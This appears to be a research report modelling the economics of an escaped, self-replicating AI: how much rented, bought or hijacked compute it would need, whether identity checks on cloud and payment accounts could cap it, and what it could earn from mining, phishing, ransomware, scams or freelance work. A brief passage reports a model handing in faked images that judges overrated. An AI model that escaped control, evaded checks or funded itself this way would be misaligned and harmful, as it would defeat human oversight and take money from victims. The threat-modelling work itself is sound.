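In 2024, participants in an online discussion among AI safety researchers tried the same exercise for a hypothetical model of 10 terabytes. They spread it over 20 eight-chip servers, passing each word fragment from one to the next over an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second. The connection was the bottleneck, so the servers would have used only about 20% to 25% of their computing power. The participants judged this borderline but probably workable. At the October 2026 index price, those 160 chips would cost about $440 an hour, or $3.8 million a year. Today, eight servers of B200s would hold the same model with room to spare, for about $610 an hour at late-November prices.

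The minimum purchase is a low barrier to entry for an AI that can already earn money at scale. It matters most in the first weeks, when a single copy has to raise about $32,000 for its first month's rent and pass any identity checks. A smaller escaped model would face a lower barrier, but it would presumably earn less too.

### Computing power outside the rental market

**Consumer chips.** Epoch AI's figure for the stock of chips leaves out gaming cards, a great many of which are in homes and shops around the world. They add less usable computing power than one might expect from their number, because a high-end card typically has 24 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would need more than 40 of them. If the cards are in different homes, the connection between them is a much worse problem than before, since a home line that uploads at 100 megabits per second is 80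 times slower than the link that was already borderline in the 2024 estimate. Gaming cards would mostly be useful to a rogue AI that needs only a small model.

**Purchased servers.** Buying a chip costs more upfront than renting one, but much less afterwards. Suppose an H100 with its share of a server costs $40,000 and lasts four years. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so an H100 would need about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about $1,200 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over four years, hardware and electricity together would cost about $1.28 an hour, less than half the October rent. In the invented market with an elasticity of 1, that would raise the sustainable size from 3,650 chips to about 7,800, before paying for premises, repairs and repair staff.

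The AI would get there slowly. At the start, when each chip earns $7.26 an hour more than its rent, one chip takes 11 days to earn a month's rent for another and about 230 days to earn the $40,000 to buy one. A sensible AI would probably rent while it was growing fast and buy later, much as firms do. It might have to wait for delivery. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late August Nvidia indicated that production could fall about $100 billion short of demand in the following year. The servers left unsold in November may have eased the shortage for a buyer with cash.

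**Hijacked machines.** Each hijacked H100 would save a rogue AI about $24,000 a year. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports on an October 2026 attack in which a malicious agent looked for AI models left exposed online and hijacked them to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns a little money but doesn't give the agent a place to run a copy of itself. For that, it would need a machine with about a terabyte of chip memory, and owners of such machines tend to notice when they slow down.

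How much computing power hijacking could add depends on how long the AI keeps each machine before its owner wipes it. If the AI captured 100 eight-chip servers a month and kept each for a month on average, it would hold a steady 800 chips and save about $19 million a year in rent. To match what $100 million a year can rent, it would have to capture about 525 such servers a month.

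## Do identity checks on cloud and payment accounts set a ceiling?

A copy of the AI that has earned its first month's rent for computing still needs a supplier that will accept its money. Whether identity checks cap the AI's growth depends mostly on how many suppliers require them, because a customer refused by one can try another.

### Who checks what

| Supplier | What it looks at | When | Legal duty in late 2026 |
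|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Name, address, identity documents, owners of a company | At opening, then through automatic monitoring of payments | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Crypto exchanges | Much the same | Before a customer trades or withdraws | Yes, in the US, the EU and most large markets |
| Stablecoin issuers | Identity of people who buy or redeem tokens directly | When someone opens an account with the issuer | In the US, by January 2027 at the latest |
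| Cloud companies | Usually a means of payment and contact details, sometimes company papers | At sign-up, and when a customer wants more chips | None in the US for ordinary customers |
| Data centres and exporters handling advanced chips | Where the customer and its owners are based | Before large deals | US rule in force since 19 November 2026 |

Because an AI has no passport, Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency, where whoever has the secret key controls the funds and nobody can disable the wallet. The AI must still find suppliers that accept cryptocurrency, or change it into ordinary money at an exchange that requires identity documents. Cryptocurrency payments are also irreversible, as Allen and colleagues note, so sellers have one less commercial reason to check who is paying. A shop that accepts a stolen card, by contrast, loses the money when the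 bank reverses the payment.

Stablecoins are crypto tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually a dollar each. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025, brings their issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. Issuers must identify their account holders and be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it. The identity check applies only to people who deal with the issuer directly, so someone who receives tokens from a customer does not go through it. The issuer can still freeze those tokens, but a freezing order has to name an address, which requires an investigation, and in this scenario nobody is investigating the AI.

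From 10 July 2027, the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation will bar banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts, but it won't cover software that lets people hold their own keys.

Laws like these apply to listed types of business, and the lists grow slowly. American investment advisers were due to be added on 1 January 2026, but FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of the anti-money-laundering rules, postponed their duties to 1 January 2028. Neither the American nor the European list includes companies that rent out computers.

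### Checks on people who rent computers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department tried to fill that gap with a proposed rule from its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains, the companies would also have had to report deals with foreigners that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Comments closed that April, and no final rule seems to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. In 2026, VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, still described the final text as yet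 to come.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about an account in an American's name, because the company's duty would have ended once it established that the customer was American.

Egan and Heim's earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), proposed that cloud companies check anyone buying more than a set amount of computing power, measured in total operations. The threshold was meant to catch developers of the most advanced models and leave everyone else alone, so it would miss a rogue AI almost entirely. If it were 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs, a copy on sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to reach it. The whole invented population, running on 3,650 chips, would need more than ten months at full speed, and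 it would probably not rent all the chips from one company. Egan and Heim also leave aside, sensibly for their purpose, computing power used for running models, which is what a population of copies mostly needs.

Export controls offer another route. The bureau has held since 2009 that renting out a computer is not an export, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the American think tank IAPS. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS notes that the Senate's version covers only the rental of bare machines, so a listed company could still train a model on a managed service. The Senate's version applies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

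In November the bureau used its existing powers to attach the condition to the chips instead of the rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to certain foreign-based or foreign-owned companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. To comply, exporters and data centres must check who owns their customers. The threshold for computing power is 12 million points of "total processing performance", summed across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would cost $18 million a year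 at the October index price and run 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

The rule is poorly suited to catching a rogue AI, which has no headquarters. Data centres must find out which country a customer belongs to, and they can do that thoroughly without learning whether a human runs the business. A side effect of the rule could matter more. A data centre that has to trace the owners of its large customers will probably demand company papers from all of them, so an AI might find it harder to get a thousand chips in one place than a hundred.

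In March the US government withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). VOVE ID reports that by January some chip export licences already required customer checks.

Before November, Chinese companies were reportedly using 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely, which IAPS estimates would raise China's total computing power by about 60%. That is more than the 500,000 guessed earlier for the whole pool open to newcomers, although most of it was presumably on long contracts. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legality of some past arrangements contestable. Much of this renting was probably lawful, so it is poor evidence that checks fail, but it shows how much computing power customers the US government distrusts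 could rent while the law left a gap.

### The argument over whether anyone can stop the payments

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, posted by Charbel-Raphael Segerie in May 2024, started an argument among AI safety researchers about whether such checks would limit a rogue AI's growth. One of them argued that crime is hard to stop but payments for compute are relatively easy to stop. In this researcher's view, an AI becomes more visible as it runs more copies, and one that spends millions of dollars on computers is in effect a large criminal organisation that can be caught in the same ways as any other.

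Most of that case depends on investigators. Without them, it holds only if sellers of computing power turn the AI away in the ordinary course of business, without knowing what it is.

Another researcher thought this had no hope of keeping the AI out altogether. Too many untracked chips are for sale around the world, often with hardly any checks, and an AI could get people to deal with sellers on its behalf. Even if the US and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might not, perhaps to attract AI talent. A third participant pointed out that the authorities would have to control who buys or rents even a single eight-chip server, a very ordinary purchase. Someone else reported having rented three such servers the week before without any identity check. That is one anecdote from 2024, but nobody in the discussion seems to have found it surprising.

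Both sides accept that checks could keep a rogue AI from most chips. Even the researcher who thought exclusion hopeless also thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the supply, and declined to claim that they could get even 5% of all GPUs. If 35 million H100-equivalents are running, as estimated, 5% would be about as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The two sides disagree about whether keeping an AI from most chips would be enough to stop it, which depends partly on how many chips it could afford anyway.

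### What happens when only some suppliers check

Take the guessed pool of 500,000 chips, and suppose that some of them belong to suppliers whose checks the AI can't pass. The rest are open to it. Suppose too that ordinary customers stay with their present suppliers, so that the AI bids only against the tenants of the open ones. With an elasticity of 1 both for the AI's work and for the other tenants' demand,

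*sustainable size = affordable chips × open chips ÷ (affordable chips + open chips)*

where "affordable chips" means the number the AI's income would cover if the rent stayed at $2.74. In the invented market that number is 3,650. The last column shows a market a hundred times larger.

| Share of the pool closed to the AI | Open chips | Sustainable size, income of $87.6 million a year | Sustainable size, income of $8.76 billion a year |
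|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 3,620 | 211,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 3,600 | 148,000 |
| 90% | 50,000 | 3,400 | 44,000 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 2,110 | 4,930 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 440 | 500 |

When nine in ten suppliers turn it away, the smaller population ends up only 6% smaller than it would otherwise be, because it needs only a fraction of the remaining tenth. The larger population loses about four-fifths of its chips. If half of the market refused, it would lose about 30%.

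In practice, ordinary customers have identity documents, so when the AI drives up rents at the open suppliers, some of them will move to suppliers that check identity and free up chips for the AI. If they moved freely, the smaller population would stay at about 3,620 until more than 99% of the pool was closed to it, and the larger one would fill all 50,000 open chips in the 90% case. Checks would then have no effect on what the AI pays until it ran out of chips at the open suppliers, and at that point they would stop its growth entirely.

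High rents also give suppliers a reason to drop their checks. In the last row for the smaller population, 440 chips share an income of $10,000 an hour, so each rents for about $22.70 an hour. A supplier that dropped its checks could at first earn about $1.4 million a year more from an eight-chip server than one that kept them. If checks are voluntary, some supplier will probably drop them. If only some countries require checks, suppliers in the others could still earn the extra money. A ceiling therefore requires legal duties to check identity in nearly every country with many chips, and even the US currently has no such duty for ordinary cloud customers.

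Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies, platforms or governments over self-sovereign agents "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread itself over several providers and countries and use its own wallet to avoid depending on any one institution. The table mostly supports this, since a population of a couple of thousand chips survives even with 99% of the pool closed. But prevalence determines how much computing power a rogue AI could hold. Checks covering 90% of the pool would not eliminate the larger population, but they would reduce it by 167,000 chips.

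### How much gets past the checks

Nobody has measured how often screening stops the customers it is meant to stop, because those who get through don't report it. The evidence comes from related kinds of fraud, where some cases end up in court.

In July 2025 an American judge sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs under stolen identities. The scheme brought in over $17 million. The workers got jobs at more than 300 American companies that missed the fraud, even though an employer holds interviews and fills in tax forms, and so normally learns far more about a new recruit than a cloud company learns about a new customer. The case may overstate how easily a rogue AI could pass identity checks, because the workers were real people with human helpers inside the country, and court cases leave out failed applications.

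Official estimates of how much criminal money the authorities stop are very low. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put it at less than 1% of what criminals launder, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European authorities froze or seized about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. These figures are old, and they combine routine screening with police work, so screening alone must have caught less. But they leave out money that criminals never made because a bank turned them away, and there is no good estimate of that.

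Stolen cryptocurrency can be hard to freeze even though anyone can follow it on a public ledger. After thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported two months later that investigators could still trace about 69% of it but that only 3.8% was frozen. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from another exchange, Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as the news site The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). At the October index price, that sum would rent about 260,000 H100s for a year, though renting that many would push the price up. Freezes after a theft like this depend on investigators hunting for the money and circulating lists of addresses, so even a good recovery would overstate how well routine screening stops money nobody has reported missing.

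Fewer cases involve computing. The OECD's *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, collects press reports of Chinese firms gaining access to H100s despite export controls. Identity documents may also be getting less reliable. TRM Labs' *Artificial intelligence* reports that fake identities, including synthetic ones for KYC checks, are now produced on an industrial scale, but adds that AI has also made it much faster to trace money and spot suspicious patterns. TRM Labs sells tracing tools, so it has reason to stress both the threat and the remedy.

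If identity checks worked like a tax and took 2.2% of everything the AI earned, its sustainable size in the invented market would fall from 3,650 chips to about 3,570 with an elasticity of 1, and from 13,320 to about 12,740 with an elasticity of 2. To stop a population of 1,000 chips from growing at all, the checks would have to take almost 73%, leaving $2.74 of each chip's $10.

Accounts also add to the AI's costs. If each account costs $1,000 in fees and lost deposits, runs one eight-chip server and lasts three months before an automatic rule closes it, the hourly cost of a chip rises by about 6 cents and the sustainable population falls by 2%. For account costs alone to halve the population, each account would have to cost about $48,000.

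The first account is different because an AI with one copy has no other copies to support it while it looks for a supplier. If everyone it approaches turns it down before its cash runs out, it never starts growing. Identity checks are therefore most likely to work against an AI that has just escaped and has little money and nobody to vouch for it. Once it has several suppliers, a refusal delays it and costs it a little money.

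## How much can a rogue AI earn before demand runs out?

An AI that has found suppliers willing to rent it computers still needs income to pay them. In the invented market, selling twice as much work brought in the same money or somewhat more. Real sources of income differ in this respect, so it makes sense to sort them by how everyone's combined earnings change as more copies join in.

In a fixed pool, such as cryptocurrency mining, the total stays the same however hard anyone works, so a newcomer can only take a share from someone else. In a shared pool, such as phishing (tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake website), extra effort eventually shrinks the total, because each theft removes money that another thief could have taken and makes people more careful. In an open pool, such as ordinary paid work, the total can grow as the AI's copies multiply, because lower prices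 bring in buyers who would otherwise have gone without.

### Mining pays a set amount

Mining is how cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero keep their records. Computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and collects new coins. The currency's rules fix how many new coins are issued, so adding machines does not produce more. Most miners team up and split each reward in proportion to the computing power they contribute.

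Criminals favour Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and can be mined efficiently on ordinary computers. Its network pays miners 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or roughly 158,000 a year. At $300 a coin (the price is volatile), that is $47 million a year, so a miner that won every coin could rent about 2,000 H100s. A miner on rented machines would earn far less, because miners with cheap electricity and their own hardware keep adding machines until the reward barely covers their costs, which leaves no margin for someone paying rent.

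Criminals avoid the problem by mining on other people's computers. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) examines about 4.5 million malware samples collected from 2007 to 2019, of which 1.2 million were miners. Using public records of mining pools' payments to wallet addresses found in the malware, it estimates that criminals had mined 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million. Monero launched in 2014, so the traced campaigns together earned about $12 million a year, enough to rent 500 H100s today. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out mining scripts hidden in web pages, and the dollar value depends on when the criminals sold. But even three times as much would rent only about 1,500 H100s for all the criminals combined.

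Entry was also cheap. Forum sellers charged about $35 on average for a disguised Monero miner, and some gave it away in exchange for a 2% cut. As a form of routine screening, the mining teams banned accounts that looked like networks of hijacked machines, so forum members advised keeping each network below 2,000 machines.

### Phishing can shrink the total

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) applies a model from the economics of fishing to phishing. The money that phishers could steal is a stock that regrows as people open accounts and deposit wages. Each theft shrinks the stock by the amount stolen, and possibly by more, because victims guard what they have left. The stock settles at the size where thefts match regrowth. More phishing makes the stock smaller, so yearly takings rise with effort up to a peak and then fall, until at the extreme there is nothing left to steal.

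Nobody can keep others from using the stock, so new phishers keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than the next-best job would pay. A single owner would stop adding phishers much sooner, at the point where total profit is highest.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose the first chips that a rogue AI uses for phishing earn $50,000 a year each, and that earnings per chip fall in a straight line to zero at 8,000 chips:

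*yearly earnings per chip = $50,000 × (1 − number of chips ÷ 8,000)*

With rent at $24,000 a year, the AI breaks even at 4,160 chips. Now suppose it learns to do more phishing with each chip.

| Phishing done per chip | Sustainable size | Stolen per year at that size | Most profitable size | Profit at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 4,160 | $100 million | 2,080 | $27 million |
| Twice as much | 3,040 | $73 million | 1,520 | $58 million |
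| Four times as much | 1,760 | $42 million | 880 | $77 million |

In the earlier market with an elasticity of 1, doubling the work per chip left the sustainable size unchanged. Here, doubling it cuts the size by more than a quarter, because each chip uses up the stock twice as fast. Herley and Florêncio reach the same result for human phishers, arguing that the easier phishing gets, the less phishers steal in total. Copies that shared one wallet and limited how much they took could still profit greatly from the improvement.

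A rogue AI that phished would compete with human phishers. Herley and Florêncio expect phishers with low costs to drive out those with high costs, so an AI that worked more cheaply than people could end up with most of the money available from phishing, though the total would have shrunk.

"A Profitless Endeavor" answers the objection that phishing was too new in 2008 for its profits to have settled by arguing that profitable openings fill fast. News of Klondike gold reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out within six months, and the gold was mostly gone by the summer of 1899. English privateers, who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625, lost their excess profits within about four years. The paper also argues that people will phish at a loss because they hope for a jackpot or believe stories of easy money. An AI that tracked its earnings accurately would presumably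 quit sooner, but until then it would be competing with people who don't.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and spoofing (forging a sender's identity), more than for any other crime. Losses from these complaints came to only $216 million, about 1% of total reported losses, or roughly $1,100 per complaint. That figure understates what phishing is worth, since a stolen password often leads to a crime that the FBI counts under another heading.

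Investment fraud, by contrast, led to 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses, or about $118,500 per complaint. The biggest part is cryptocurrency investment fraud, in which a scammer befriends someone online, steers them to a fake trading platform and shows them fake profits. The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour.

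That workforce is a barrier to entry, and Herley and Florêncio's argument depends on there being none. They accept that a pool can stay on the rising side of the curve, where more effort brings in more money, if something keeps newcomers out. Long scams need weeks of patient conversation with each victim, which language models can do cheaply. So the kind of fraud that suits a rogue AI best may also be the furthest from saturation. In the FBI's figures, that kind of fraud is worth about forty times as much as phishing.

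Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Scams linked by payments to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Large operations are more likely to buy tools anyway, so AI probably accounts for only part of the difference.

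### Ransomware is filling up

Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or steal them and threaten to publish them, and demand payment. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments that year, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024. The amount paid per claimed attack therefore fell by about a third. The share of victims who paid fell to 28%, a record low.

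Chainalysis mostly credits companies that recover better from attacks, regulators who discourage paying, and police who broke up the large gangs. But there are also signs of crowding. The average price gangs pay specialists for access to a hacked company fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which the research firm Darkweb IQ blames on an oversupply.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that 117 ransomware groups listed victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 the quarter before, and that 42 of them were doing so for the first time. They named 2,830 victims, the most on record. The gangs publish these lists themselves, so the lists are a poor measure of attacks. One group, for example, apparently posted a batch of old cases in July.

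Victims also learn not to pay. The gang CL0P has run the same scheme five times. It buys a secret flaw in widely used business software, copies data from as many companies as possible and demands money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid after the first campaign, in 2021, and that CL0P probably made tens of millions of dollars. Coveware, which negotiates with such gangs on behalf of victims, argues that the method has since become much less effective.

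Companies now have even less reason to pay. Coveware's third-quarter report, *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), describes leaked chat logs that named several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Nearly 80% of the incidents Coveware handled ended without payment. If a thousand copies of one AI all used the same trick, their victims would presumably be quicker to learn not to pay than CL0P's were.

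For those who do get paid, the sums are large compared with the cost of running a copy. The median payment in Coveware's cases was $400,000, slightly more than a year's rent for two servers running a trillion-parameter model. Chainalysis puts the median for 2025 at $59,565, which would cover about eight weeks. The medians may differ partly because Coveware counts only the victims it helped.

Police hunt ransomware gangs, so these figures may understate what a rogue AI could take if nobody hunted it. In this scenario, police would leave the AI alone but keep arresting its competitors.

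### How far to trust the crime figures

Estimates of cybercrime losses can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and they are often too high. Herley and Florêncio explain why surveys tend to exaggerate. Victims are rare, so if they are five times as likely as other people to answer a survey, it will overstate their number almost fivefold. Estimates of losses are distorted even more, because nobody can report a loss below zero, while a single wild claim can dominate the average. A 2006 survey for the US Federal Trade Commission put identity theft losses at $15.6 billion. The estimate would have been $27.9 billion if its analysts had kept one respondent's implausible claim of $485,000.

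One estimate puts American phishing losses at $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of the figure the research firm Gartner had published. It comes from multiplying the 165 million Americans online by the 0.37% who type a password into a phishing site each year, the perhaps half of those who lose control of an account, and the median loss of $200. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

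The FBI's 2025 total of $20.9 billion comes from complaints rather than a survey, so it leaves out victims who did not complain. The shortfall can be large. The same report puts ransomware losses at $32 million, while Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransomware payments worldwide. The FBI calls its ransomware figure "artificially low" because some victims state no loss and others report to a field office instead.

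beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America report that tries to correct for this. The report uses the FBI's data to estimate the "true" cost at $148.2 billion, 7.1 times the FBI's total. Its figures for cryptocurrency losses ($80.7 billion) and AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion) are also about seven times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation applied one multiplier to everything. If people who lose their savings complain more often than people who lose $50, a single multiplier overstates the total, perhaps by a lot.

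Blockchain records don't rely on anyone's memory, but criminal payments still have to be identified. Chainalysis counts only payments to wallets it has linked to criminals, so its ransomware totals rise as it finds more wallets. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million, later raised it to $892 million, and expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. TRM Labs, which runs a separate count, puts 2025 at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026). The two competitors' figures for 2025 differ by only about 6%, so ransomware is probably the best-measured of these markets.

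Burns Koven (2026), testifying to a US Senate committee on behalf of Chainalysis, estimated that scams took in $17 billion in cryptocurrency worldwide in 2025. Thieves who broke into exchanges and wallets took another $3.4 billion, and *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports that about 59% of it went to North Korea. Income from these thefts is irregular, and the Bybit robbery alone made up about two-fifths of the 2025 total. The Binance theft in October 2026 was nearly twice as large as all of 2025's thefts combined.

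The table converts each figure into computing power, assuming that the AI captures a tenth of the market, which is about the share that the leading human gangs hold. The two largest ransomware groups together accounted for one in four victims listed in the third quarter, though no group had more than 6% of Coveware's own cases.

| Source of income | Yearly amount | H100s that a tenth would rent | Likely error |
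|---|---|---|---|
| Monero mined by malware | $12 million | 50 | Too low |
| Phishing and spoofing, FBI | $216 million | 900 | Too low; some losses appear under other crimes |
| Ransom payments | $820 million | 3,400 | Slightly too low |
| Cryptocurrency thefts | $3.4 billion | 14,200 | Varies greatly from year to year |
| Cryptocurrency scams | $17 billion | 70,800 | Unclear |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 87,000 | Too low, but larger than what criminals keep |

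The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. American victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud reported $7.2 billion in losses to the FBI, and much of that is presumably included in the $17 billion. The chip counts assume the October rent, but an AI renting tens of thousands of chips would push the rent up.

### Honest work can grow with supply

Freelance marketplaces are an obvious place for an AI to sell honest work, since buyers hire strangers there by the project. Upwork, one of the largest, reported that clients spent about $4 billion through it in 2024, and its rival Fiverr reported about $1.1 billion. These figures are reliable because they come from company accounts and the marketplaces take a cut of each payment. But they leave out deals that clients and freelancers make directly, and nobody seems to have a good total for the whole market. Even the number of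 workers is uncertain. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people did gig work online.

A tenth of the $5.1 billion is already more than the AI could get from ransomware. It would rent about 21,000 H100s, enough to run about 1,300 copies on two servers each. Freelancing is a small part of the open pool, which in principle includes anything a person can do at a computer, work worth trillions of dollars a year in wages.

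There is little evidence that this pool grows when prices fall. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients may be spending their savings on more ambitious projects, but they may also be taking the money from their other projects. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from good news about AI and work.

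The best evidence of how much of this work an AI can do comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AIs on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified Upwork freelancers in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

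The share of freelance projects that the best AI model completed at professional quality rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for the new model and between 17.9% and 21.3% for the other models in its table.

These scores leave out costs, but some rough arithmetic on profit is possible because the Center for AI Safety, which helped to build the index, set a spending limit for each project in its July update. The 240 projects were worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each. If an agent's successes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects, and clients paid only for accepted work, it would on average have earned this much:

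| Model | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 |

None of them would have made money if they had spent up to the limit. An agent need not spend that much, though, and the prices include the AI company's markup, which an AI running its own copy would not pay. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the expected pay per attempt rises to $248. If it also spent $150 per attempt, it would clear nearly $100, and it would break even if the projects it got right paid only $363 on average. By this calculation, honest freelance work probably became profitable for the best agents during 2026.

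A copy that pays $1,050 a day for two servers would need 1.75 accepted projects a day at $600 each, or a little over four attempts a day if two in five succeed. A model that works on many jobs at once could plausibly manage that if it found enough clients. The index doesn't measure how hard it is to find clients, because every project on it comes from a client who has already decided to buy. A new freelancer with no reviews may bid on dozens of jobs before winning one, and a client who gets bad work wants a refund and leaves a bad review.

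An agent also has trouble telling which of its own attempts are good enough to send. When the Center for AI Safety had AI models judge GPT-5.5's results, they overrated them nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 handed in faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry. Some of the recent gains came from adding a second agent that inspects the work like a demanding client and sends it back for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. These inspections raise the cost of every project, including those that fail anyway.

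Other tests from 2026 each cover part of the question. *E-Commerce Bench* tracks revenue and cash, but only in simulated shops. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. No published test seems to have an agent find real clients, do the work and pay its own computing bill, then report the money left over, which would show whether a copy breaks even.

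### Moving to the next market

A general-purpose AI can leave a market once it has filled it. When selling logos no longer covers its costs, it can translate documents, then keep accounts, then run scams. On this view, a saturated market does not stop the AI from growing, because it can take its savings and chips into the next one. The fully self-sovereign agent that Qu and colleagues describe would do this by monitoring its earnings, failures and bans, testing changes in a safe environment, and undoing any that make things worse.

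A rogue AI's sustainable size is the sum of the copies that each market can support. If the AI spreads its copies sensibly, it will move them between markets until the last copy in each one just breaks even. The total depends mostly on how quickly the markets get worse as the AI expands from the best ones to the next best.

Suppose the best market is the invented one, worth $87.6 million a year with an elasticity of 1, and each further market is smaller than the one before by a fixed proportion. The last column adds a cost of $10 million a year for staying in each market, which covers accounts, advertising, bad debts and keeping up with changes. The AI skips any market worth less than that cost.

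| Size of each further market | Sustainable size, no cost to stay | Sustainable size, $10 million a year per market |
|---|---|---|
| No further markets | 3,650 | 3,230 |
| Half as large as the one before | 7,300 | 5,200 |
| 10% smaller than the one before | 36,500 | 23,800 |
| Same size | No limit | No limit |

If each market is half the size of the last, switching at most doubles the AI's size, however many markets there are. If each is a tenth smaller than the last, switching multiplies it by at most ten, or by about seven if staying in each market costs something. The argument from switching is therefore strong only if the AI can enter many markets of nearly equal size.

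The AI's skills limit which markets it can enter. The best agent's score of 41.3% across 23 fields still leaves most projects beyond it, and Qu and colleagues warn that agents that rewrite their own methods can get worse at things they could already do. Buyers in a new field are also hard to win over, because a good record as a translator does little to persuade someone who needs a bookkeeper. Separate markets also draw on the same customers' budgets, so a small shop that has just paid for a logo, a website and product photographs has less to spend on whatever the AI offers next.

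The AI may not be able to tell which markets are best, so it might find a better one later. Even so, there is reason to expect its returns to decline as it enters more markets. Markets that are cheap to enter fill with competitors, as ransomware seems to be doing now that access to a victim costs $439. Markets that still pay well usually have a barrier to entry, such as the need for a reputation, a licence or weeks of work on each victim, which the AI must also overcome. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes Herley and Florêncio's description of cybercrime as "a relentless, low-profit struggle for the majority", although a few criminals do well. An AI as good as those few could earn far more than the average until its own copies crowded the market.

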